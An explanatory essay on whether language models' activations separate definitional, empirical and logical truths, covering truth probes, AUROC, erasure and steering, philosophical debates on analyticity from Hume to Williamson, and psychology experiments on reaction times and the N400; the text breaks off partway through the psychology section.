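# Do Language Models Separate Truths of Definition, Fact and Logic?

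## What does it mean for a model to separate kinds of truth?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. To predict the next word, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step. Researchers can record these lists and check whether they differ in some regular way between true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and false ones, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". If the difference were reliable, people could compare what a model writes with what its internal activity indicates, even on matters they cannot check themselves.

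However, sentences are true for different reasons. A triangle has three sides because of what "triangle" means, so nobody needs to measure one. Paris is the capital of France because of how the world happens to be, so people have to check or be told. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, whatever the letters stand for. The examples below, the first pair shortened, come from a dataset that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues built to compare such statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

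| Kind of truth | What settles the matter | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The meanings of the words | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Observation or testimony | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | Inference from the form of the statement | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |

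False statements can be sorted into the same kinds. "Berlin is the capital of France" is empirical because observation would show that it is false. Philosophers dispute whether the three kinds are really distinct, but the labels are clear enough to use in experiments.

### Layers and activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe two steps within each layer. An attention step brings in information from other tokens. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list separately. Both steps add their result to the list and leave the old contents in the sum. If h is the list that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling:

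h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. These running lists are the model's activations. In the largest model that Ying and colleagues study, a version of Llama with 70 billion adjustable numbers, each list is 8,192 numbers long.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is an arrow in that space, and a point's position along it is a weighted sum of the point's numbers. A truth direction is one along which true statements tend to lie further forward than false ones.

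A model produces a separate list of activations for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which to read. The lists at the end of a sentence are a natural choice, because by then attention can have gathered information from the earlier words. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activations at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. Ying and colleagues instead average the activations over all the statement's tokens.

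### How to build a truth probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021) describes the general setup in *Probing Classifiers*. The model turns an input x into a representation f(x) at some layer, and the probe maps f(x) to a property z. Training the probe doesn't change the model. For a truth probe, z is "true" or "false".

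Researchers start with statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements about facts that their models very probably have right. This matters because the labels record what is true in the world, but a model's activations can reflect only the truths it learned in training. If a probe failed on obscure chemistry, researchers couldn't tell whether the model lacked a truth direction or hadn't learned the chemistry.

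Next, the researchers run each statement through the model, record its activation at the chosen layer, and fit a direction to the results. There are two common ways to do the fitting. Difference of means takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression looks for a list of weights w such that

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

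is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, where w·x is the weighted sum of the numbers in activation x. A computer starts from arbitrary weights and nudges them repeatedly to reduce the error. The recipe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) is typical. It takes the activation at the final token, subtracts the average over the dataset, and fits the weights without a constant term, so that the result is a pure direction through the origin.

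Logistic regression and difference of means can find different directions for truth in the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature that also varies across the dataset lies along another, not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature because this separates the training examples more cleanly. The resulting direction classifies statements well, but it is not the one along which the model encodes truth. Difference of means avoids this tilt as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. The choice of method therefore matters more for learning how the model represents truth than for classifying statements.

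Whichever method they use, researchers score the probe on held-out statements, which were not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark fit on 80 per cent of a dataset and test on the rest. Held-out statements are necessary because, with 8,192 numbers per activation and only a thousand statements, some direction will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The usual score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Google's course page *Classification* explains it as the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For a truth probe, the positive examples are the true statements. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, so reversing its output would bring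 it above chance.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* illustrates this with two imaginary forecasts of which of six houses will flood. One gives every house a probability of either 51 or 49 per cent, while the other's probabilities range from 99 per cent down to 1. Both rank every house that floods above every house that stays dry, so both get an AUC of 1.0.

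### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that four empirical statements gave these values (all invented):

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | True | (4, 1) |
| Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | True | (2, 3) |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | False | (1, 2) |
| Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. | False | (1, 0) |

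The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1). The difference of means is therefore (2, 1), and the probe scores any new activation (x, y) as 2x + y.

We can now score four held-out empirical statements. The two true ones have activations (3, 1) and (2, 0) and score 7 and 4. The two false ones have activations (1, 3) and (0, 1) and score 5 and 1. A true statement can be paired with a false one in four ways. The true statement scores higher in three of these pairs (7 against 5, 7 against 1, 4 against 1) and lower in one (4 against 5), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

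The same probe, fitted on empirical statements, can also score statements of another kind, such as logical ones, without refitting. Its transfer from empirical to logical statements is how well it scores the logical ones.

### Four questions in one

A model could "separate" the kinds of truth in at least four senses. The invented numbers are enough to show that a model can separate them in one sense without doing so in another.

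It could mean that a probe can identify the kind of a statement from its activation, whether the statement is true or false. To test this, researchers would train a probe on the labels "definitional", "empirical" and "logical" instead of "true" and "false". Kinds that are separate in this sense can still share a truth direction. Imagine four logical statements whose activations match those of the four held-out empirical ones, except that the second number is always 10 higher. A probe could identify the kind from the second number. The truth probe would score each logical statement 10 higher than its empirical counterpart, so their order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.75.

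Kinds of statement also differ in wording, so a probe in this test might detect only words such as "if" and "then", which are common in logical statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes that probing studies in general train a classifier on the wording alone, with no access to activations, and treat its score as the baseline. That baseline is probably high for predicting the kind of statement, unless researchers have matched the sentences for wording.

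A different question is whether one truth direction works for all kinds of truth, and the natural test is whether a probe trained on one kind transfers to another. Suppose this time that the logical statements have the same four activations as the held-out empirical ones but with the labels exchanged, so that (1, 3) and (0, 1) belong to true statements and (3, 1) and (2, 0) to false ones. The empirical probe now gets an AUROC of 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is the reverse of the earlier case, because the truth direction does not transfer and the kind cannot be read from the activations, which are the same for both kinds.

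Good transfer is fairly direct evidence that the kinds of truth share something in the model. Poor transfer is harder to interpret, and Ying and colleagues argue that earlier work drew overly strong conclusions from it. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the training statements, and training a probe finds only one. That direction may mix one that works for every kind of truth with others that work only for the kind in the training data, so the probe may transfer poorly even if a shared direction exists. A fairer test is to train a single probe on all the kinds together and see whether it does well on each.

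A model can have a truth direction shared by all kinds of statement and also directions specific to each kind. For example, the toy activations could have a third number that is high for true definitional statements, low for false ones, and unrelated to truth for all other statements. A probe trained on all the kinds could still succeed using only the first two numbers, so its success would not show whether the third exists. To find a kind-specific direction, researchers have to remove the shared one first and then check whether a new probe, trained on one kind only, can still tell true from false.

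Finally, a model might separate kinds of truth by how it reaches its verdict. A probe reads activations at one point in the computation, and two different computations can leave the same result there. For "Paris is the capital of France", a model might retrieve a stored association between two names. For "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c", it might have to combine the parts of the sentence. Both routes could produce the same direction in the activations. Barez and colleagues call a description of such a route a circuit, which includes the attention and MLP steps involved and the flow of information between them.

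One way to trace a route is to swap activations between two runs. Marks and Tegmark have the model judge whether the city of Toronto is in Canada and store its activations. They then run the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", replacing one activation at a time with its stored counterpart. If a swap at one token and layer pushes the answer from "false" towards "true", the answer depends on that activation. Repeating this for several kinds of statement and comparing which layers and tokens matter would give evidence about whether the model judges them by the same route, which a single probe's score cannot provide.

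### Present is not the same as used

A probe with a high AUROC shows that information about truth is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing, because the probe is fitted after the model is trained, without regard to what the model then does with the activation. Barez and colleagues point out that information can be left over from earlier processing and never used again. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, adds that later layers may be unable to use everything a probe can decode.

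The probe may also have found something other than truth, such as predictability, since true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. Negated statements help to tell the two apart. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely next word is "France", which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark include negated statements for this reason. They also include text with no factual content that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word, to test how well a probe could do using predictability alone.

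To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and watch its output. Erasure removes from an activation h whatever lies along a probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Removing the direction w = (2, 1) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0.2, −0.4), which the probe scores as 0. The probe would score every other activation as 0 after the same removal, so true and false statements would no longer differ along this direction. If the model then gets worse at judging statements, it was probably relying on the removed information. If its performance doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

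Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. In the toy example, adding (2, 1) moves the average false statement from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the position of the average true statement. Researchers shift a false statement's activation in this way and check whether the model now answers "true" when asked about it. If its answers change consistently, that is evidence that the direction influences them. But Barez and colleagues warn that an added direction can disturb several features at once, or act through a pathway that the model does not normally use, so even a successful steering experiment does not explain how the model reaches its verdict.

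## Are there really three kinds of truth?

At first, philosophers who sorted truths by their grounds found two kinds, not three. David Hume (1748), in *Sceptical Doubts Concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divides everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. People can discover relations of ideas, which include geometry and arithmetic, by thought alone. Euclid's theorems, for example, would hold even if nature had never produced a circle. But the opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" contains no contradiction, so thought alone cannot show that it is false.

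Hume's division puts "A triangle has three sides" and "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c" in the same group, because denying either leads to a contradiction. Dividing truths into three kinds requires a second boundary, between definitions and logic. Philosophers have since disputed both boundaries.

### Kant, Frege and Carnap on truth by meaning

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant calls a judgment analytic if the concept of its subject already contains its predicate. "All bodies are extended" is analytic because the idea of a body includes taking up space, so people only have to analyse the subject to find the predicate. Kant calls a judgment synthetic if the predicate adds something new, as in "All bodies are heavy".

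Kant also asks how people know a judgment to be true. Knowledge is a priori if it is independent of all experience, and a posteriori, or empirical, if it rests on experience. He takes necessity as a sure mark of the a priori, because people can learn from experience that something is so, but never that it must be so. So he can claim that some truths, such as 7 + 5 = 12, are both synthetic and a priori. He argues that the concept of the sum of 7 and 5 contains only the idea of uniting the two numbers, not the number that results. To arrive at 12, people have to go beyond the concept and count, for instance on their fingers. If Kant is right, arithmetic is neither definitional nor empirical, and logic alone doesn't establish it.

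The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) describes several problems with Kant's idea of containment. Containment is hard to apply to "If Bob is married to Sue, then Sue is married to Bob", which seems just as analytic as Kant's examples. It can also give a different result from Kant's second test, which is whether denying the judgment leads to a contradiction. Denying "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" means denying that bachelors are unmarried, so the sentence passes the contradiction test. It fails the containment test because the concept of a bachelor contains nothing about the moon.

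In 1884, the German logician Gottlob Frege replaced containment with proof, defining a truth as analytic if it can be proved from general logical laws and definitions alone. The encyclopedia's example is "All pediatricians are doctors". Replacing "pediatricians" with its definition gives "All doctors that specialize on children are doctors". This is a logical truth because it stays true whatever we substitute for its non-logical words. For example, replacing "doctors" with "cats", "specialize on" with "chase" and "children" with "mice" gives "All cats that chase mice are cats", which is still true. Without the definition, the original sentence is not a logical truth, because the same kind of replacement can turn it into "All mice are cats", which is false.

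The three-way distinction is clearest in Frege's definition. A logical truth stays true however its non-logical words are replaced. A definitional truth becomes a logical truth when synonyms are substituted. An empirical truth is neither of these and must be established by observation. On this account, definitional truths are much closer to logical truths than to empirical ones.

Frege wanted to place arithmetic on the analytic side too. In a letter that Heck (2019) quotes, he wrote that definitions and logical laws alone could prove the first principles of computation. He did not think this made arithmetic trivial, because a long proof can reach conclusions that nobody saw in the definitions. He did not extend the claim to geometry, where he accepted appeals to intuition that he rejected in number theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gottlob Frege*). The original programme failed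 when Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from one of its axioms. Frege had assumed that every predicate has a set of the things it applies to. The predicate "is not a member of itself" would then have a set that belongs to itself if and only if it does not. Philosophers have since proved something close to Frege's result, but from principles that not everyone accepts as pure logic.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, held that analytic truths come from the rules of a language. People who set up a scientific language can lay down "meaning postulates", such as that whatever is red is coloured, and any sentence that follows from these rules is analytic in that language. This covers cases that Frege's method cannot easily handle. There seems to be no way to define "red" as "coloured and something else" without using "red" again, so there is no synonym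 to substitute. The approach is also intuitive. If someone decides that "schmuncle" will mean "unmarried uncle", then "A schmuncle is an uncle" seems to be true only because of that decision.

### Three contrasts that come apart

"Analytic" concerns meaning, "a priori" concerns knowledge, and "necessary" concerns whether things could have been otherwise. For a long time many philosophers treated the three terms as names for one group of truths. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1972) that a sentence can have one of these properties without another.

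One of Kripke's examples is "Water is H₂O". Chemists needed experiments to find this out, so it is not a priori. If a planet's lakes held a clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition, he argues, that liquid would not be water, only something that looks and tastes like it. If he is right, nothing could be water without being H₂O, and the sentence is a necessary truth that people know by observation. The metal bar that once served as the standard for the metre is an example of the opposite combination. The people who used the bar to fix the unit did not have to measure it to know that it was one metre long. But the bar would have been longer if someone had heated it, so it was not necessarily one metre long.

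| Statement | Do the meanings settle it? | Can people know it without observation? | Could it have been false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bachelor is married. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is the capital of France. | No | No | Yes |
| 7 + 5 = 12 | Frege: yes; Kant: no | Yes | No |
| Water is H₂O. | No | No | Kripke: no |
| The standard metre bar is one metre long. | Disputed | Kripke: yes, for those who fix the unit by it | Yes |

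This matters for experiments on models because a dataset with three labels has to merge three distinctions into one. "Water is H₂O" would belong with the sentence about bachelors if a model's activations reflected necessity, but with the sentence about Paris if they reflected how people come to know things.

### Quine's circle

The most influential attack on this three-way division is *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, by the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1951). Quine begins with two sentences, "No unmarried man is married" and "No bachelor is married". He has little difficulty with the first, which stays true under every reinterpretation of "man" and "married". His target is the second, which becomes a logical truth only if we may replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". The problem with definitional truths is therefore to explain what makes two expressions synonymous.

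Quine argues that we can't explain why "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms by saying that "bachelor" was defined that way. Dictionary compilers are empirical scientists who report how people already use words. They write "unmarried man" beside "bachelor" because they believe the two were synonyms before the dictionary existed. Quine thinks a definition creates synonymy only when someone introduces a new symbol purely as an abbreviation, and few ordinary words began that way.

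Another answer is that two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never changes the truth of a sentence. Quine sets aside trivial failures, such as "bachelor of arts", and asks whether the test is strict enough. Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties, swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" never changes the truth of a sentence, so the phrases pass the test even though they differ in meaning.

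Adding the word "necessarily" to the language makes the test stricter. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, so if the terms are interchangeable, "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" must also be true. The heart and kidney phrases fail this version of the test, as they should. But the test works only if "necessarily" applies to analytic truths and nothing else, so people have to understand "analytic", the word they set out to explain, before they can use it. Quine compares the argument to a "closed curve in space" because it explains analyticity by synonymy, synonymy by necessity, and necessity by analyticity again.

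Quine then turns to Carnap's artificial languages, in which explicit rules list the analytic sentences. From such a list we learn which sentences are called analytic, but not what "analytic" means. If the rules list certain sentences merely as true, we still need to know why these truths count as "rules" when other truths do not. In the revised version of the essay, Quine compares this to asking which points in Ohio are starting points, when any point can be one, depending on the journey.

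Quine later added an argument about logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people could adopt them by convention only through general rules, such as "every sentence of the form 'if A then A' is true". To get from this rule to "If it rains, it rains", they have to reason that the sentence has this form and is therefore true, which already uses logic. Conventions may explain why a schmuncle is an uncle, but they cannot be the only source of logical truth. This is a reason to separate definitions from logic, even if Hume was right to contrast both with facts.

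### The web of belief

One way out of the circle is to explain meaning through evidence. On the verification theory, the meaning of a statement is the way experience would confirm or disconfirm it, and an analytic statement is one that every possible experience confirms. Quine replies that single statements do not have their own separate evidence. If a thermometer reading conflicts with a prediction, the prediction may be wrong, but the thermometer may also be faulty or disturbed, or the physics behind its design may need correction. Experience tests beliefs together, and people can respond to a conflict by changing different ones.

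Quine therefore pictured knowledge as a web. Reports of observation lie near the edge, where people revise them readily, while mathematics and logic lie near the centre, where a change would disturb almost everything else. In principle, people could revise any statement, or keep it by changing enough others. On this view, the sentences that philosophers call analytic are ones that people are very reluctant to give up. Quine described the whole as "a pale grey lore, black with fact and white with convention", and doubted that any part of it was purely one or the other.

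Critics have objected to both halves of this picture. A successful test need not confirm every background assumption it relies on, least of all the arithmetic that every rival theory would also have used. And how firmly people hold a belief is a poor guide to whether it seems true by definition. Almost nothing would persuade people that there have never been black dogs, yet nobody thinks "There have been black dogs" is true by definition. "A fortnight is two weeks" does seem true by definition, but it is hardly central to anyone's view of the world.

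### What survives of the distinction

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They pointed out that people who learn the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree on how to apply them to new sentences, which would be hard to explain if the distinction had no basis. They also argued from examples. We wouldn't believe someone who said that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, but we know what it would be like for that to be true. If the speaker said instead that the child was an adult, we wouldn't know what to make of it, and we would suspect them of using "adult" in an unusual sense.

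The second example also bears on Quine's claim that people could revise any statement. People can give up a sentence because they change their minds about the world or because they change what its words mean, and Grice and Strawson argue that only the first kind of change counts against analyticity. Doctors who adopt a better test for polio don't change what "polio" means. If campaigners extend "bachelor" to women, they give the word a new meaning, which doesn't show that "Bachelors are men" was false. Quine would answer that the difference between these cases is what he wants someone to explain. That is fair, but a distinction can be real even if no one has a good theory of it yet.

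In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam took a position between the two sides, arguing that there are analytic truths but that nothing of scientific importance depends on them. Physicists once defined kinetic energy as half of mass times speed squared. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced the formula, but physicists went on talking about kinetic energy. Because the term appears in many laws, any one of them could be revised. "Bachelor" is different because the only basic way to tell whether a man is one is to find out whether he has married.

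Jerry Fodor objected that there are many other ways to identify a bachelor, such as asking his friends. These ways depend on marital status, but that kind of dependence isn't enough to make a statement analytic. Doctors once recognised polio by symptoms such as paralysis, and every other way of telling depended on those symptoms. Yet it was never true by definition that everyone with polio is paralysed.

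Paul Boghossian, in *Analyticity Reconsidered* (1996), argued that philosophers had confused two ideas of analyticity. A sentence would be analytic in a metaphysical sense if its meaning alone made it true. Boghossian rejects this idea, because every sentence is true only if it means that something is so and that thing is so. The meaning of "Copper is copper" determines what the sentence says, but copper also has to be copper for it to be true. A sentence is analytic in an epistemic sense if understanding it is enough to be justified in believing it. Boghossian defends this idea, at least for logic. People who refuse to infer "It is raining" from "It is raining and it is cold" do not seem to mean what we mean by "and", so accepting the inference is part of understanding the word.

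Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), argued that people can fully understand a sentence and still reject it. One invented speaker, Peter, believes that "Every F is a G" implies that there are some Fs. Because of a conspiracy theory, he also believes that there are no foxes and so no vixens. Peter therefore denies "Every vixen is a vixen". He is wrong, but he learned English normally and uses "every" and "vixen" competently in conversation. Real experts provide similar cases. The logician Vann McGee published an alleged counterexample to the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B", and nobody concluded that he did not understand "if". If understanding even the simplest logical truths doesn't guarantee that someone will accept them, the same is probably true of definitional truths.

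Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Bealer (1998), in *Analyticity*, reports that several prominent philosophers reject Quine's arguments, but that scepticism about a privileged class of analytic truths prevails. The objections to Quine show that "A fortnight is two weeks" differs in some way from "Paris is the capital of France", but not that a sharp line separates the two kinds of truth. They also give no procedure for classifying a new sentence.

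### One truth property or several

A separate dispute is whether truth itself is the same property for every subject matter. The distinctions so far allow "true" to mean the same thing everywhere, with only the grounds differing, much as one person can be rich by inheritance and another by work. Pluralists about truth think the property can vary too. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposes that any property counts as truth for a subject matter if it satisfies certain platitudes, such as that to assert something is to present it as true. The property might be correspondence to the facts for statements about physical objects, while a statement about what is funny might be true if people have good reason to accept it and would still have that reason however much more they learned.

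Christine Tappolet raised a difficulty for such views in 1997 that also applies to the three kinds of truth. Consider this argument: no bachelor is married; John is a bachelor; therefore John is not married. The first premise is true by definition, while the second premise and the conclusion are empirical. In a valid argument, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. If the premises were true in two different senses, it would be unclear what the argument preserves. The simplest explanation is that both premises share a single property of truth. Michael Lynch's *Truth as One and Many* (2009) tries to reconcile this single truth with the different kinds by treating truth as a role that different properties can fill. The role is the same in every subject, and valid arguments preserve it.

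Deflationists deny that truth is a substantial property. They hold that calling "Snow is white" true says little more than that snow is white. Doug Edwards, a pluralist, has criticised this position at length, and Wyatt's *In defence of the villain* argues that deflationists can resist the critique. Experiments on models are unlikely to decide between these positions. A truth direction that works for every kind of statement would fit a single truth property, but it would also fit Lynch's shared role. Directions specific to one kind of statement might reflect only different grounds.

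### Hard cases in the data

These disputes affect how datasets are labelled. Ying and colleagues label "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O" as definitional, perhaps because it reads like a dictionary entry. But people used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and in the early nineteenth century the chemist John Dalton gave water the formula HO. Dalton understood the word but was wrong about the substance. The sentence is analytic by Frege's test only if "water" and "H₂O" are synonyms, and this history suggests that they are not. If Kripke is right, the sentence is necessarily true, but that doesn't make it true by definition.

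"Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is labelled "empirical", but its status changed in the opposite direction, from true by convention to empirical. In 1742 Anders Celsius used the boiling and freezing points of water to fix a scale with a hundred degrees between them. He put 0 at boiling and 100 at freezing, and others soon reversed the order. As long as the boiling point at standard pressure fixed the scale, nobody could have discovered that water boils at some other number of degrees. The sentence then had the same status as the one about the metre bar. In 1954 an international conference tied the temperature scale to a different fixed point, the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid and vapour exist together. Since 2019 the definition has rested on a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. The boiling point can now be measured, and at standard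 pressure it is about 99.97°C, so the sentence is only approximately true. Quine had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that the artificial origin of a stipulated truth does not linger.

One example labelled "logical" is "99 < 100". It is not a logical truth in the strict sense, because reinterpreting the numerals can make it false. If "99" and "100" exchanged meanings, the sentence would mean that 100 is less than 99. It does follow from definitions, if we define 100 as the number after 99 and "less than" as coming earlier in the count. Frege would therefore call it analytic, provided that numbers can be defined in purely logical terms. Kant would call it synthetic and a priori. Another example with the same label states that the contrapositive of "If P then Q" is "If not Q, then not P". It is about logic, but it is true because of what logicians mean by "contrapositive", so by Frege's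 account it belongs with the definitions.

Even the dataset's statement that a triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles is only partly a definition. If we define a triangle by its number of sides, we can infer the number of angles with a little geometry, and vice versa.

A few doubtful labels do little harm in a dataset with about 1,200 statements of each kind. They would do more harm if the definitional group contained many chemical formulas and similar scientific statements. A model might then treat that group like facts only because many of the statements in it are facts.

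### Three predictions

None of these philosophers was describing a language model's activations, and Frege insisted that the justification of a truth has nothing to do with the thoughts someone happens to have. To get a prediction about a model from a theory of truth, we have to assume that the model's activations somehow reflect the grounds of a statement. If the prediction fails, this assumption could be wrong rather than the philosophical theory.

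With that assumption, Frege's view implies that definitional truths should group with logical ones. A definitional truth becomes a logical truth once we substitute synonyms, so a probe trained on definitions should transfer better to logical statements than to empirical ones. Erasing the information a probe can use to recognise definitional truth should also impair recognition of logical truth more than recognition of empirical truth.

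Quine's view suggests that statements differ by degree in how firmly they are embedded in everything else the model has learned, with no gap between definitions and facts. A probe could sort the three kinds well on average even if Quine is right, because it can easily separate the two ends of a continuous range. Intermediate cases are more informative. On his view, "Water is H₂O" should fall between "A fortnight is two weeks" and "Paris is the capital of France", and "There have been black dogs" should lie close to the supposed truths of meaning.

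The third possibility is based more on how models learn than on any philosopher's view. "A fortnight is two weeks" and "Paris is the capital of France" both appear in a model's training text, and the model could store both as associations between words. If so, definitions should group with facts, and models should have the same difficulty with rare definitions as with rare facts. Logical truths should form a separate group, because there are infinitely many of them and a model cannot have stored them all. Ying and colleagues find truth directions that definitional statements share with empirical and fictional ones, which fits this prediction. But Frege's view predicts the same grouping for sentences like the one about the formula for water, because they aren't definitions by his test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a definitional set containing only sentences like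 the one about the fortnight.

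## Do people judge the three kinds of truth differently?

Psychologists study how people judge sentences indirectly, by measuring how long a judgment takes, how the voltage on the scalp changes during reading, or where activity rises in the brain. None of the classic experiments compares definitional, empirical and logical truths side by side, but several compare two of these kinds, or close relatives of them. One scanned people's brains as they judged statements on subjects from mathematics to the meanings of words.

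### How long people take

In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed people as they judged short sentences such as "A robin is a bird". They thought of memory as a hierarchy of linked categories. *Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, gives the example of "Airedale", which is linked to "dog", which is linked to "mammal", which is linked to "animal". On this view, people store the fact that animals breathe only at "animal". They follow one link to confirm that an Airedale is a dog, but three to confirm that an Airedale breathes. Judgements should therefore take longer when more links separate the two ideas, and Collins and Quillian found that each link added roughly 75 thousandths of a second.

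On this theory, people remember that an Airedale is a dog but infer that it is an animal. Both seem to be the same kind of truth, so if the theory is right, the kind of truth doesn't determine whether people remember it or infer it.

Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed a different theory in 1974, in which a concept is a list of features. Some features are defining, meaning everything in the category must have them, and others are merely characteristic. For birds, having feathers might be defining and flying characteristic. People first compare two concepts on all their features at once. They answer "true" if the overall match is very good and "false" if it is very poor. If the match is somewhere in between, they then compare the defining features alone. This extra step explains why people are slower to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is.

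Such typicality effects are common. *Issues in Semantic Memory* (Shoben, Rips and Smith, 1978) explains that if people consider apples more typical fruit than strawberries, they should confirm "An apple is a fruit" sooner than "A strawberry is a fruit". The definition of "fruit" covers both equally well, so people who just looked up the definition would have no reason to be slower with strawberries. In the feature model, people often don't reach the definition. They answer "true" because apples resemble other fruit, which is a fact about apples.

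Psychologists have disagreed about whether the way the mind represents meanings bears on Quine's scepticism about truths of meaning. Arnold Glass and Keith Holyoak linked feature models to that scepticism, and network models like that of Collins and Quillian to the defence of analytic truth. Shoben and colleagues rejected the link, arguing that whether a sentence is analytic depends on how meanings are related, not on how anyone represents them. They borrowed a comparison from Frege, who likened the meaning of "moon" to the image of the moon inside a telescope, which is the same for every observer. He likened each person's idea of the moon to the image on that observer's retina. In this comparison, psychologists study people's ideas, which correspond to the retinal images.

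But Shoben and colleagues did identify a question that experiments could answer, which is whether people have a mental procedure that picks out all and only the analytic sentences. Neither type of model needed one. Both gave the same explanation of how people confirm "Some bachelors are unmarried" and "Some women are writers", though the second is plainly empirical. Either type could have included such a procedure, for instance one that consults only defining features, or only links that hold because of what the words mean. The reaction times therefore didn't show whether people have one.

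Later researchers often failed to find the effect that Collins and Quillian's theory requires, in which people respond more slowly when categories are further apart in the hierarchy. The effect is hard to test with familiar categories, because people may have learned "Whales are mammals" as a separate fact instead of inferring it. Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people new categories. In one experiment, people could work out the hierarchy from the properties of coloured shapes, and so judge whether "All pink things are empty" was true. In another they learned nested categories of invented bugs, and in a third a whole tree of new categories. The expected pattern appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which people memorised the hierarchy as pairs of category names. The researchers concluded that people can store knowledge in a hierarchy and draw inferences from it, but avoid doing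 so when they can.

Murphy and colleagues report that psychologists have also largely given up the idea of defining features, although the rest of the feature model has lasted better. This is a problem for the view that definitional truth is a distinct kind of knowledge in people. A statement like "A whale is a mammal" may be a memorised fact for one person, an inference for another, and a judgement of similarity for a third.

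### Words that are hard to fit

Reaction times include everything from reading the sentence to pressing the button. Electrodes on the scalp give a more detailed record of what happens in between. Researchers average the voltage over many sentences, lined up at the moment a chosen word appears in each, to find the typical response to that word. Part of the response is a dip towards negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, which is why it is called the N400. It is larger when the word is hard to fit into its context. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard described it in 1980 using sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Printing a suitable last word in larger type did not produce an N400, so it is not a response to every kind of surprise.

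In 2004, Peter Hagoort and colleagues used the N400 to compare errors of meaning with errors of fact. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) call this a key study. On a traditional view, people first work out what a sentence means and only then check it against what they know about the world. If so, the brain should register an error of meaning earlier than an error of fact. Thirty people read Dutch sentences one word at a time. In some sentences, Dutch trains were yellow, which Dutch people know to be true. In others, the trains were white, which is false but makes sense, or sour, which hardly makes sense.

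Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The two responses began at about the same time, peaked at the same time and were distributed similarly over the scalp, though the response to "sour" was slightly stronger. In brain scans with the same materials, a single region low in the left frontal lobe responded to both errors. Readers noticed the factual error as quickly as the error of meaning, which is strong evidence against the traditional view.

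However, the brain responded differently to the two errors. After "white", the recordings showed a burst of fast rhythms, at about 40 cycles per second, that did not appear after "sour". After "sour", a slow rhythm of four to seven cycles per second grew stronger than in the other sentences. The fast burst seemed to come after the N400 had started, so it may reflect something that happens after the reader has had difficulty with the word.

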